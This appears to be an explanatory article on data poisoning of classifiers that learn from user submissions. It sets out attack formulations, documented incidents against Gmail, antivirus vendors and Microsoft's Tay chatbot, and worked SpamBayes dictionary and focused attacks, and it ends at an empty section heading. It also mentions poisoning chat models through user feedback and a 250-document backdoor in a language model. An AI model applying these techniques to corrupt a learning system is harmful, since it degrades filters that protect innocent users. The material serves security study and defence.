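# Data poisoning of classifiers that retrain on user submissions: class-level and instance-level attacks

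## How a classifier that learns from its users can be poisoned

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and ham (legitimate email), a malware detector sorts files into malicious and harmless ones, and a moderation system sorts posts into allowed and prohibited ones. Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and many keep learning after release because spammers and malware authors keep changing what they send. Updating a classifier repeatedly as new data arrives is called incremental training, and much of the new data comes from the system's own users.

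In a data poisoning attack, the attacker submits examples, called poison points, to change what the classifier learns. In a class-level attack, the attacker wants the classifier to fail on a whole class of inputs, for instance by sending all legitimate email (ham) to the spam folder. In an instance-level attack, the attacker wants to change the prediction for one chosen input, called the target, such as a single message or file, and leave other predictions alone. The incidents that the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists, including attempts on Gmail's spam filter, all depended on models that kept updating after release.

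### From one submission to everyone's predictions

Suppose a Gmail user reports a newsletter as spam. According to Google's *User report*, a help page for administrators, reports of "spam", "not spam" and "phishing" train the system to identify similar messages in future. The user's report labels the newsletter, which can then serve as a training example. The next update changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute predictions. If one model serves all users, the updated model also sorts the mail of people who never saw the newsletter. An attacker can therefore harm users whose mailboxes they cannot access.

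Other systems learn from user feedback. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online service that checked uploaded PDF files for malware and let users confirm or dispute the verdict. A malicious user could gradually degrade the detector by disputing correct verdicts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes the same vulnerability in a travel agent built on a language model, which learns from user feedback which flight providers people prefer.

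The update takes one of three common forms. In full retraining, the operator fits a new model to the whole accumulated history. A poison point stays in the data until somebody removes it, though its share shrinks as honest examples accumulate. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) compares full retraining with a sliding window, where the operator trains on only the newest examples, called the training window, and discards the rest. A poison point drops out once the window has moved past it, but counts for more while it is inside. For example, a thousand poison points make up 0.1% of a million-message archive but 5% of a 20,000-message window.

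Both kinds of retraining happen either on a schedule or when a monitoring tool detects a change in incoming data. Production systems commonly default to the schedule, according to *When to Retrain* (2026), and the old model keeps serving until the new one is live. A poison point has no effect until then.

The third form updates the model after each example. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, study the standard rule for this, online gradient descent. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, it reads

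w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇loss(w(t); x(t), y(t))

Here w(t) is the list of weights at step t, x(t) is the new example and y(t) is its label. The loss measures how badly the current weights fit that label. The gradient ∇loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it improves the fit. The learning rate η sets the size of each update and usually shrinks over time.

In a toy spam filter, each word has a weight, a message's score is the sum of its words' weights, and a positive score means spam. With the logistic loss, a common choice, training on an example labelled spam raises the weight of each word in it by η/(1 + e^score), where η is the learning rate. In this example, η is 0.1 and a legitimate message of five different words has a score of −2. If an attacker submits a copy labelled spam, each weight rises by 0.088 and the score rises to −1.56. If no honest message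 containing those words arrives in between, the sixth copy raises the score above zero, and the filter blocks the message.

By then each of the five words has gained about 0.43, so any other message that contains two of them has also moved 0.86 towards spam. A class-level attacker wants as much of this spillover as possible, but an instance-level attacker has to limit it because every misclassified ham message might alert somebody. Discarding the poison points after use doesn't help, because changing one example in a system that updates step by step alters every later set of weights, as Wang and Chaudhuri point out.

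### What the attacker controls

The poison budget is the number of poison points, or the share of the training data, that the attacker controls. It depends on how many accounts the attacker can run and how much each may submit. A crowd of new accounts is also conspicuous. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* lists a sudden 400% rise in five-star ratings from a single region or range of internet addresses as a warning sign. Many laboratory attacks assume budgets that would be hard to get in practice. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) note in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that attacks on overall accuracy need a relatively large part of the training data, such as 10% or 20%. Controlling that much data in a system with millions of honest users would require a great many accounts.

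Attackers usually have wide control over the content they submit, within the limits of the medium. A malware sample, for example, still has to run. Their control over labels varies much more. Gmail users supply the label when they press the report button, and PDFRate users also supplied labels. Malware vendors often work differently. NIST notes that anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or some other outside method then label it. An attacker who can't choose the label has to create examples to which an honest labeller will give the desired label.

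Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) show in *The security of machine learning* that poisoning a spam filter may not require any mislabelled email. In their example, a spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same words, so a filter that looks only at single words cannot tell them apart. When someone correctly labels the harmless message as ham, the filter learns to let the sales pitch through. The trick would be harder if the sales pitch contained words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra".

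Barreno and colleagues see timing as the main limitation of this attack, because the filter has to retrain on the preparatory messages before the campaign starts. An attacker who knows the schedule can submit these messages shortly before a retraining run, while one who does not must start early and hope that they are still in the training window.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Researchers often assume that an attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the learning algorithm, which gives a worst case. An attacker who knows less can collect similar data, train a substitute model and use it to compute the poison points. Biggio and Roli (2017) add in *Wild Patterns* that every attacker knows something about the target, since anyone who attacks a spam filter knows that it learned from email.

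Poisoning changes the model, whereas evasion disguises an input so that the existing model misclassifies it. The same messages can do both. A spammer who adds innocent words to a message to get it past the filter is evading it. If the filter then trains on such messages, correctly labeled as spam, it learns to treat the innocent words as signs of spam and starts filtering out legitimate mail that contains them. The messages have then poisoned the filter, whether or not the spammer intended it.

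### The attacker's problem as a two-level optimisation

A poisoner cannot set the model's weights directly and can only choose examples from which somebody else's training procedure will compute them. Biggio and Roli therefore write the problem as one optimisation nested inside another. With D for the honest training data, P for the poison points and K for the budget:

choose P, with at most K points, to maximise G(w*)

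where w* is the w that minimises loss(D and P together; w)

The lower line is the defender's ordinary training. The upper line is the attacker's goal G, measured by running the trained model on inputs the attacker has not altered.

An attack is class-level if G is the error over a class, such as the average loss on ham, and instance-level if G rewards a wrong answer on one input. An instance-level G usually also penalises errors on everything else. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) write the instance-level goal as minimising the sum of the loss on ordinary examples with their true labels and the loss on the target with the label that the attacker wants.

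A class-level attacker may also want to leave the other classes unaffected. In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao (2020) distinguish an attack that pushes predictions for all inputs towards one "supplanter" class from an attack that ruins predictions for one "victim" class while preserving accuracy on the others. They consider the second harder because poison points from a single class tend to affect predictions for neighbouring classes too.

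Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation, because evaluating each candidate set of poison points requires training a model on it. Many attackers would simply submit mislabelled examples instead. The formula is still useful as a benchmark, because it gives the most damage an attacker could do with a given budget.

A model that updates after each example is the product of a sequence of steps and need not minimise the loss on any set of examples, so Wang and Chaudhuri replace the lower line with the sequence of updates. The order of examples now matters, and the attacker chooses positions in the stream as well as content. The attacker's goal can take two forms. In a semi-online attack, only the final model counts, and the attacker maximises G(w(T)), where T is the last step. For example, an attacker may need one message to arrive next Tuesday, in which case T falls on Tuesday.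 In a fully-online attack, such as making a mail service misbehave for months, every model along the way counts, and the attacker maximises the sum of G(w(t)) over all steps.

### How these terms relate to the usual ones

The literature mostly uses other names, many of which come from Barreno and colleagues, who sorted attacks along three axes: influence, security violation and specificity. Influence separates causative attacks (poisoning), which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks (evasion), which only exploit the existing model. Security violation separates integrity attacks, which let harmful inputs through, from availability attacks, which block legitimate ones. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks on a particular instance to indiscriminate attacks on a wide class of instances.

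Class-level and instance-level attacks differ on the third axis. Barreno and colleagues treat the axes as independent, so poisoning a spam filter can take four forms:

| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: ham gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Train the filter to pass one prepared spam message | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any of several variants of a spam message | Train the filter to block legitimate email in general |

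Three of the cells translate easily, but the lower left one does not. A spammer with many variants needs only one to get through, which is a much weaker requirement than making the filter fail on spam as a class. Barreno and colleagues call each axis, and this one especially, "a spectrum of choices".

Later authors tend to merge the second and third axes. Cinà and colleagues pair indiscriminate poisoning with availability and targeted poisoning with integrity, and NIST follows them. This shorthand works for many image classifiers, but it doesn't fit an attack meant to suppress a single legitimate email, such as a rival's bid for a contract. In the older scheme, this instance-level attack is a targeted attack on availability. Muñoz-González and colleagues keep the axes separate and state that an availability attack can be targeted or indiscriminate.

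For problems with more than two classes, Muñoz-González and colleagues also classify attacks by the kind of error the attacker wants. An attack is error-specific if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and error-generic if any wrong answer will do. This distinction is separate from how many inputs the attack affects. Zhao and Lao use the same terms differently. Their "error-generic" attack pushes every input into one chosen class, which Muñoz-González and colleagues would call error-specific.

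"Targeted" is the least consistently used term. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) it means an attack on one known input. In work on federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and a server combines the results, it often means an attack on a class. *GShield* (2025) and *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) both use it for relabelling every example of a source class as another class, which is a class-level attack even if it barely affects other classes. In the 2020 paper, this relabelling usually cut recall on the source class, the share of its members that the model recognises, by more than 6%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, recall on the uninvolved classes changed by at most 0.34%.

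Subpopulation attacks fall between class-level and instance-level attacks. They target a group of similar inputs smaller than a class, such as invoices from one supplier. Jagielski and colleagues introduced them and point out that the attacker doesn't need to know exactly which inputs will arrive.

A backdoor is a learned response to a trigger pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker must add the trigger to the input at prediction time. Some papers, including *Fragile Giants* (2024), count backdoors as targeted attacks. The distinction matters because a backdoor does not work on an input that the attacker cannot edit, such as somebody else's email.

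In a clean-label attack, every poison point carries a label that a human checker would accept. The term describes the poison points rather than the attacker's goal, so a clean-label attack can be class-level or instance-level. The reworded watch advertisement is a clean-label attack because a reviewer who checked every label by hand would have let it into the training set.

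## Attacks recorded on deployed systems

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) is the clearest public account of users trying to poison a live classifier. Elie Bursztein, a Google researcher, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to skew the Gmail filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

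A spammer could poison a filter that retrains on user reports by sending a campaign to accounts they control and clicking "not spam" in each one. Bursztein calls this "model skewing" because the attacker tries to shift the boundary the classifier has learned between good and bad inputs. That description makes it a class-level attack. But a spammer gains nothing when a rival's spam gets through, so the spammer groups Bursztein describes may have wanted a subpopulation attack that let through only their own campaigns. Bursztein doesn't say which messages they reported.

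He also doesn't say how many false reports or accounts were involved, what share of the training data the reports made up, whether they were used in training at all, or how much extra spam reached inboxes. Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and some undisclosed techniques, so skewing one component might not have changed the final verdict. He recommends limiting each user's contribution and testing new models before release, but doesn't say what stopped these four attempts. The attempts show that attackers thought poisoning Gmail was worth trying several times in a few months, but not that it worked, since they may have kept trying because earlier attempts had failed.

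### Feedback that punishes legitimate content

Bursztein describes a second kind of attack, "feedback weaponization", in which people abuse ratings or reports to get legitimate content penalised, whether to hurt a competitor or to get revenge. He shows a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Attackers have also added fake engagement to other people's legitimate content, either to conceal their own activity or to get an innocent owner punished for cheating.

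Most of these attacks resemble instance-level poisoning because they have a single victim, but they poison a classifier only if the platform trains it on the feedback. If a platform hides any post that collects 50 reports, 50 fake reports will hide a post without changing any model. Similar posts are unaffected, and deleting the reports undoes the damage. If the platform trains a classifier on the reports, the classifier may start to penalise similar posts by other people, and the operator has to repair the model as well as restore the post.

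Bursztein's main example is from 2017, when a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app on Google's and Apple's app stores to lower its ranking. The attack had one target, but he doesn't say that either store trained a classifier on the ratings, so this may not have been an attack on a classifier. A ranking based only on the average rating would fall without any learning. For such cases, he advises checking whether feedback is authentic and combining it with other signals before penalising anyone.

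### Doctored files and antivirus products

The best-documented damage happened in the antivirus industry. As the volume of malware grew, security companies began swapping samples and sending suspicious files to VirusTotal, a Google service that collects information about files and shares it with the companies. This helped them find new malware faster, but Reuters reported in August 2015 that it also let them copy each other's verdicts instead of examining files themselves.

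Two Russian antivirus companies tested how far antivirus vendors copied one another's verdicts. In an experiment it presented in January 2010, Kaspersky Lab told VirusTotal that it regarded ten harmless files as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had flagged them, according to Reuters. Kaspersky Lab (2015) reports uploading 20 files rather than ten. Boris Sharov, chief executive of its competitor Dr.Web, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of all the products did.

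These experiments show that an attacker may need to fool only one trusted labeller, because the others will copy the label. To cause damage, the attacker must also get a detector to generalise from the doctored file to a genuine program that people use, because a false verdict on the doctored file alone harms nobody.

Somebody managed this against Kaspersky Lab in 2012. The company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, gives the sequence of events:

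1. For several months, an unknown party used VirusTotal and similar channels to send the company slightly modified copies of three legitimate programs: the Steam games client, the QQ client and Mail.ru's game center. Each copy contained a piece of malicious code. The company later concluded that the attackers may have known where its automated systems would look for such code, and put it there.
2. The company's systems judged the copies malicious and stored them in its malware database. It received several dozen in total.
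3. The real developers released new versions of their programs. The antivirus system compared these with the database, found very similar files there and flagged the new versions as malware.

This is close to a pure instance-level attack, but unusual in that the exact target, the next release of a program, probably didn't exist yet when the attacker submitted the poison points. It is also close to a clean-label attack, because the doctored copies did contain malicious code and a human analyst might well have agreed with the label. A few dozen files, far fewer than an attack on overall accuracy would need, were enough to affect three widely used programs.

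A system that judges files by their similarity to stored examples changes its behaviour whenever somebody adds an example. Storing the doctored files therefore had the same effect as retraining would in another kind of classifier, though Kaspersky doesn't describe retraining a statistical model.

Microsoft had a larger incident a few months later, on 7 March 2013, when its antivirus software wrongly flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility called File Scout. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, write that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. On 6 March, somebody had "poisoned" the company's systems with hundreds of crafted clean files.

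Two Microsoft researchers, Batchelder and Jia, explained how the attack worked at an industry conference in October 2013. According to their slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, the attacker inserted fragments of antivirus signatures, the patterns that scanners use to recognise malware, into harmless files. The attacker submitted about 300 of these files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address. Microsoft's automated system took them for disguised malware and generated new signatures from them. It based at least one signature on the harmless part of a file, so the signature also matched legitimate software. A partner company copied a signature and made the same mistake.

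Microsoft's detector updated itself using the attacker's submissions, and the update caused the errors. But the update consisted of new signatures, and Batchelder and Jia don't report that any classifier's weights changed. Their case is therefore weaker evidence about retrained statistical models than the word "poisoned" suggests. It is also unclear whether the attack was class-level or instance-level. They list damage to a few particular programs, as in an instance-level attack, but nothing shows that the attacker chose those programs. Microsoft assumed that the attacker was looking for weaknesses in its automation.

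A second wave began in late April 2013, with about 2,000 junk files. This time the attacker seemed to exploit a weakness in one type of signature, which identified files partly by a short checksum. Two different files can have the same checksum, so a signature for a junk file could also match a legitimate one. Microsoft found a junk file whose checksum matched that of VisualBoyAdvance, a clean program, and the wave almost caused another false detection. Batchelder and Jia warned that an attacker could next alter real malware until its checksum matched that of a chosen clean file, then wait for the antivirus company to block both. This would be a deliberate instance-level attack. They searched three months of records for signs of such an attack and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. Microsoft then changed the signature type to require a match on SHA-1, a much longer fingerprint.

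In a later attack, a single crafted file raised the impact of incorrect detections about tenfold, from about 1 in 1,000,000 in a normal month to about 1 in 100,000, according to Microsoft metrics reposted by Secure Hunter (2014).

The antivirus companies AVG and Avast had similar trouble. AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that bad samples had arrived in waves, usually four times a year, for about four years until early 2013. Avast staff found doctored network drivers in many language versions.

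Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Two anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky Lab had run a secret campaign against rivals for more than ten years, partly because Eugene Kaspersky thought they were copying his products. The company and its founder flatly denied it. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. Some attendees at a 2013 industry meeting suspected another antivirus company, while another theory was that malware authors were learning how to avoid detection. There is much stronger evidence that the attacks happened, since Microsoft, AVG, Avast and Kaspersky Lab all reported receiving doctored files.

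MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a different VirusTotal case. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had used a tool called metame to produce many variants of a single file and uploaded them within a short time. Some variants would not run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the family.

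MITRE titles the entry "VirusTotal Poisoning" and classes it as a real incident rather than a researchers' exercise, but the evidence is thin. The entry cites no references, and its summary does not identify any company whose model changed or any harmless program that a product blocked. Existing models could have recognised the variants without retraining. If the variants distorted what some model learned about that ransomware family, it would have been a subpopulation attack.

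### Tay and later chat models

MITRE also lists Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours. Users from 4chan coordinated to feed it racist and abusive language, partly through a "repeat after me" command, and Tay began posting such language. It is not clear how much the bot learned, although people often cite it as the standard example of data poisoning.

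Tay could repeat a sentence on command without learning anything from it. However, MITRE states that Tay used its conversations as training data and later produced abuse unprompted, in conversations with innocent users. If so, it must at least have stored what the attackers wrote. Microsoft's explanation was vaguer. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a spokesperson as saying that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which could mean the repeat command, learning or both. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) quotes Tay's website as saying that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, so that the experience could be "more personalized". That suggests some adaptation, but not necessarily a retrained model shared by all users. Tay wrote text instead of sorting inputs into classes, so the distinction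 between class-level and instance-level attacks fits it only loosely. The closest match is a class-level attack, because the abuse affected its behaviour in general.

Researchers are still developing ways to train chat models on what users write. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes updating a language model from logs of a user's request, the model's response and the user's next message. The next message then serves as feedback, much like a click on Gmail's "not spam" button, and anyone who can chat with the model can write one. Votes would give an attacker less control, since the attacker would have to get the model to produce the false answer before giving it a thumbs-up.

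The researchers want each lesson to apply only where the feedback supports it, because a correction that is right for one task may be wrong for another. Limiting lessons this way should reduce the spillover that a class-level attacker relies on, but it might help an instance-level attacker.

### How common the attacks are

One survey suggests that poisoning is widespread. In 2025 the polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,001 security managers in the UK and the US, and 26% said their organisation had suffered AI data poisoning in the past year, according to IO, which published the results.

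The figure probably reflects managers' suspicions more than confirmed attacks. IO counts planted backdoors, sabotaged performance and manipulated outcomes together, so the total doesn't show how many attacks came through user submissions or how many targeted a single input. According to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025), the survey's sponsor sells a data privacy and compliance platform, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

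Investigators are more cautious, though they address a wider question. Sophos' *AI Security 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on casework from a security company with more than 625,000 customers, describes evidence of entirely novel attack types as "limited rather than absent". Press coverage still relies on laboratory work. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, December 2026) explains the danger to businesses, and its main figure comes from an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

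Companies have several reasons not to publicize real attacks. One is that explaining how they spotted an attack helps the next attacker, and Bursztein advises defenders to reveal as little as possible to people probing their systems. The antivirus companies discussed the 2012 and 2013 attacks in a closed meeting. Batchelder told his staff not to try to identify the culprit, because he thought fixing the vulnerability mattered more.

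Some attacks also go unrecognised. Security executives told Reuters that the damage from doctored files was hard to assess because antivirus products raise false alarms for many other reasons, and because companies often catch a mistake after it has reached only a few customers. Instance-level attacks are more likely to be missing from the record than class-level ones, because a single misclassified email looks like an ordinary error, while thousands of false "not spam" reports stand out even if they have no effect.

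Most publicly recorded attacks are class-level attempts on classifiers that learn statistically. Gmail is the main example, and these attempts have no measured effect. The documented harm is narrower and comes from antivirus systems, where a few dozen or a few hundred files made products block particular programs. Only the 2012 attack on Kaspersky Lab gives good reason to think the attacker chose the programs in advance.

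## One spam filter attacked at both levels

The recorded incidents involve different systems and attackers, so they can't show how class-level and instance-level attacks compare on the same classifier. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) reports laboratory tests of one attack of each kind on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes is simple enough that a reader can work out the effect of a poison point with a calculator.

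In the paper's scenario, an organisation uses one copy of SpamBayes for all its staff and retrains it periodically, for example every week, on all the email they have received. The attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers, which record where an email came from. The attacker's emails always enter the training data labelled as spam.

This attacker only has to send email, which the victim then labels, whereas the spammers who tried to skew Gmail needed accounts on the system. Both attacks are clean-label, because the messages really are unsolicited junk.

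Both attacks try to get legitimate email blocked. A rival bidder might want one message to disappear. A spammer wants the filter to block so much ham that people switch it off or search their spam folders for missing messages, because either way they see more advertisements. Nelson and colleagues note that an attacker who could get messages trained as ham might do more, such as getting spam into the inbox.

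### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and counts how many spam and ham emails contain each one. The raw score of a word w is

P(w) = r_S / (r_S + r_H)

Here r_S is the share of spam emails in the training data that contain the word, and r_H is the corresponding share of ham emails. A word scores 0 if it appears only in ham, 1 if it appears only in spam, and 0.5 if it appears in equal shares of both.

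Raw scores are unreliable for rare words. If a word has appeared in a single email, and that email was spam, its raw score is already 1. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a default value:

f(w) = s/(s + N(w)) · x + N(w)/(s + N(w)) · P(w)

Here N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, x is the default score and s is the weight given to the default. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the word that appeared once gets a score of 0.75 instead of 1. After 100 appearances the default hardly matters. Gary Robinson's Linux Journal article *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* explains this smoothing and the method for combining word scores.

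SpamBayes scores a new message using at most 150 of the message's words, those with scores furthest from 0.5. It ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, including words it has never seen, which score 0.5. Peters (2003), in *Back to language issue (long)*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, explains that counting every word would create a weakness for attackers to exploit, whereas gibberish has no effect on the score under the default settings.

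The filter then combines the remaining n word scores into a message score I:

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))

S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. H and S use Fisher's method, a standard way to combine several independent tests into one. H is the probability that n random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a product no higher than that of the word scores, so it is close to 0 if the words look like ham. S is the same calculation for 1 − f(w) and is close to 0 if the words look like spam. The message score is therefore near 0 for obvious ham, near 1 for obvious spam and near 0.5 when the evidence is mixed or weak.

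By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9 and "unsure" in between. Some email programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, and others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure label on a legitimate message nearly as bad as a spam label, because the user has to either search the separate folder for the message or sort through unsure spam in the inbox.

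### What 100 attack emails do to a word

Suppose the training data contain 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, and one word appears in 5 of the spam emails and 50 of the ham emails. Its raw score is 5/55, or 0.09, so it is strong evidence of ham. The attacker now sends 100 emails containing the word, and the filter learns them as spam. The word is now in 105 of 5,100 spam emails, or 2.06%, and still in 50 of 5,000 ham emails, or 1%, which gives

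P(w) = 2.06 / (2.06 + 1) = 0.67

The word is now evidence of spam. The same 100 emails have a much smaller effect on a common word:

| Word | Score before | Score after 100 attack emails |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 spam and 50 ham emails, used in the attack | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| In 1,000 spam and 2,000 ham emails, used in the attack | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| In 5 spam and 50 ham emails, not used in the attack | 0.091 | 0.089 |

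The common word's score barely changes because 100 more appearances add little to the 1,000 it already had in spam. The attacker would have to send 1,667 emails to bring it to the neutral score of 0.5, compared with 46 for the rare word. The unused word's score falls slightly because the attack adds only spam that doesn't contain it.

An attacker therefore needs few emails to change the score of a distinctive word, and fewest for a word the filter has never seen. With the same smoothing as before, a single attack email moves a new word from 0.5, where the filter ignores it, to 0.75. This puts legitimate email about unusual subjects at risk, since the name of a new supplier or project may be new to the filter.

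A message's label depends on all its words together, so the attacker also has to know enough of them. For example, if only ten words in a message count and each has appeared in 5 spam and 50 ham emails, the message's score starts close to 0. If 100 attack emails contain all ten words, the score rises to about 0.83 and the filter labels the message unsure. If the attacker knows only five of the words, the score rises to about 0.11 and the label is still ham. An attacker can partly make up for poor knowledge by sending more email. With 300 attack emails, the score is about 0.37 (unsure) if the attacker knows five words and above 0.99 (spam) if the attacker knows all ten.

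### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

In the class-level attack, called the dictionary attack, the attacker fills each email with as many words as possible that might occur in legitimate mail, such as an entire English dictionary. After the filter learns these emails as spam, almost any legitimate message contains words with raised spam scores.

In the instance-level attack, called the focused attack, the attacker expects a particular legitimate email and sends spam containing the words it is likely to include. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving competing bids. The contractor can guess the names of the rival companies, their products and their employees. If bids follow a standard template, the contractor may know much of the remaining text.

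Nelson and colleagues show that both attacks are solutions to the same problem. Let a be the attack email, m the next legitimate email and p the attacker's beliefs about m, expressed as the probability that each word will appear in it. The attacker wants to

choose a to maximise the expected value of I_a(m), with m drawn from p

where I_a is the message score after the filter has trained on a. Two properties of SpamBayes make this easy to solve. First, adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the score of any other word. Second, raising a word's score generally raises the score of every message that contains it. The second property has exceptions, because a word that climbs from 0.55 to 0.65 begins to count and can slightly lower the score of a message whose other words look even more like spam. But in general an extra word doesn't hurt the attacker and may help.

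An attacker who knows nothing about the next email should therefore include every possible word. No email can hold them all, so the attacker uses a dictionary instead. An attacker who knows the next email exactly can leave out words that it doesn't contain, because they add nothing to the attack. Most real attackers have partial knowledge. They may know the jargon of the victim's industry, for instance, and could build a shorter list from it. Nelson and colleagues left finding the best attack of a limited length to future work.

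Unlike the usual goal of an instance-level attack, this formula has no penalty for errors on other messages. An email containing the whole dictionary would block the target just as well if the dictionary included the target's words. The focused attacker leaves out the other words to keep the emails short and to limit errors on other messages.

Even so, the attack still affects some other mail. If it turns a rival's name into evidence of spam, that evidence counts against every message that mentions the rival, including invoices and replies to old enquiries. A focused attack on one bid may therefore work more like a subpopulation attack on all correspondence about that company when the filter is SpamBayes. Nelson and colleagues don't report how much other ham their focused attacks blocked. The amount was probably small, because the RONI defence, which rejects training emails that worsen the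 filter's accuracy on other mail, caught the dictionary emails but missed most of the focused ones.

### Results of the dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues tested the attacks on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 52,790 spam and 39,399 ham emails built around the mail of the energy company Enron. For the dictionary attack, they drew a sample of 10,000 emails, half of them spam. They split the sample into ten parts and tested the filter on each part after training it on the other nine. They then added attack emails to the training data and measured how much ham the filter got wrong.

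They compared three word lists. The first was the 98,568-word dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell. The second contained the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The third included every word, to simulate the ideal attack.

With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training messages, the Usenet attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of ham. It did more damage than the Aspell attack even though its word list was shorter, because it included slang and common misspellings that people use in email but dictionaries leave out. The simulated ideal attack quickly made the filter block all ham.

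Barreno and colleagues report results for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with attack emails making up 1%. Without an attack, the filter recognised 97% of ham. After the Usenet attack, it recognised 47%, labelled 29% unsure and sent 24% to spam. After the Aspell attack, it recognised 66%.

The same attacks made SpamBayes better at catching spam. It correctly labelled 80% of spam before the attacks and at least 98% after any of the three dictionary attacks, because spam also contains dictionary words. An operator who checked only how much spam reached the inbox would think the last retraining had gone well.

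The attacker has to send much more text than the figure of 1% suggests. Nelson and colleagues report that 204 emails from the Usenet attack contain 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set, and 204 from the Aspell attack contain 7 times as many. An average email in the sample therefore has fewer than 300 tokens, and each dictionary email is more than 300 times as long. At 1% of the messages, the Usenet attack supplies about three-quarters of the filter's training text. This is a small poison budget if the operator limits the number of messages, but not if the operator limits the amount of text.

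Dictionary attacks don't need such long messages. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018) tested a related type of filter with attack emails that were as long as an ordinary spam message and filled with randomly drawn words. It also tested a shorter list, which kept only the 8,645 of 19,080 words that were more common in ham than in spam. The filter's accuracy fell faster with the shorter list. An attacker who knows what the victim's legitimate mail looks like can therefore do more harm with the same amount of text, as Nelson and colleagues' formula would suggest.

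### Results of the focused attack

For the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 ham emails at random as targets and used inboxes of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They simulated an attacker with incomplete knowledge by letting the attacker guess each word of the target with a fixed probability.

When the attacker guessed 30% of the words and sent 300 attack emails, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. The paper describes these 300 emails as 16% of the original inbox, but they are 6% of 5,000. In another test, the attacker guessed more of the words (50%) but sent only 100 emails, and the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

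Barreno and colleagues later reported results for 35 focused attacks on inboxes of about 1,000 messages. The attack emails made up 1% of the training data, which is about ten emails:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target still labelled ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

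An attacker who knows a third of the message can usually get the filter to label it "unsure", but needs to know most of it to send it reliably to the spam folder. If the email program leaves unsure messages in the inbox, the bid still arrives and the attack has failed. Both papers count "unsure" as a success, which makes sense for a dictionary attack, where the aim is to make the filter useless, but can overstate the success of a focused attack, where the attacker needs one message to go unread.

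The later attacks were also much stronger than the earlier ones. When the attacker guessed half the words, about ten emails changed the label of 94% of the targets, while 100 emails in the earlier test changed only 32%. The size of the inbox probably explains part of the difference. Many of the target's words are new to a filter trained on only 1,000 emails, and ten attack emails can raise a new word's score to about 0.95. In both papers, success rises steeply with the attacker's knowledge. The percentages are less certain because they come from small numbers of targets and vary so much between the two set-ups.

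### How the two attacks compare

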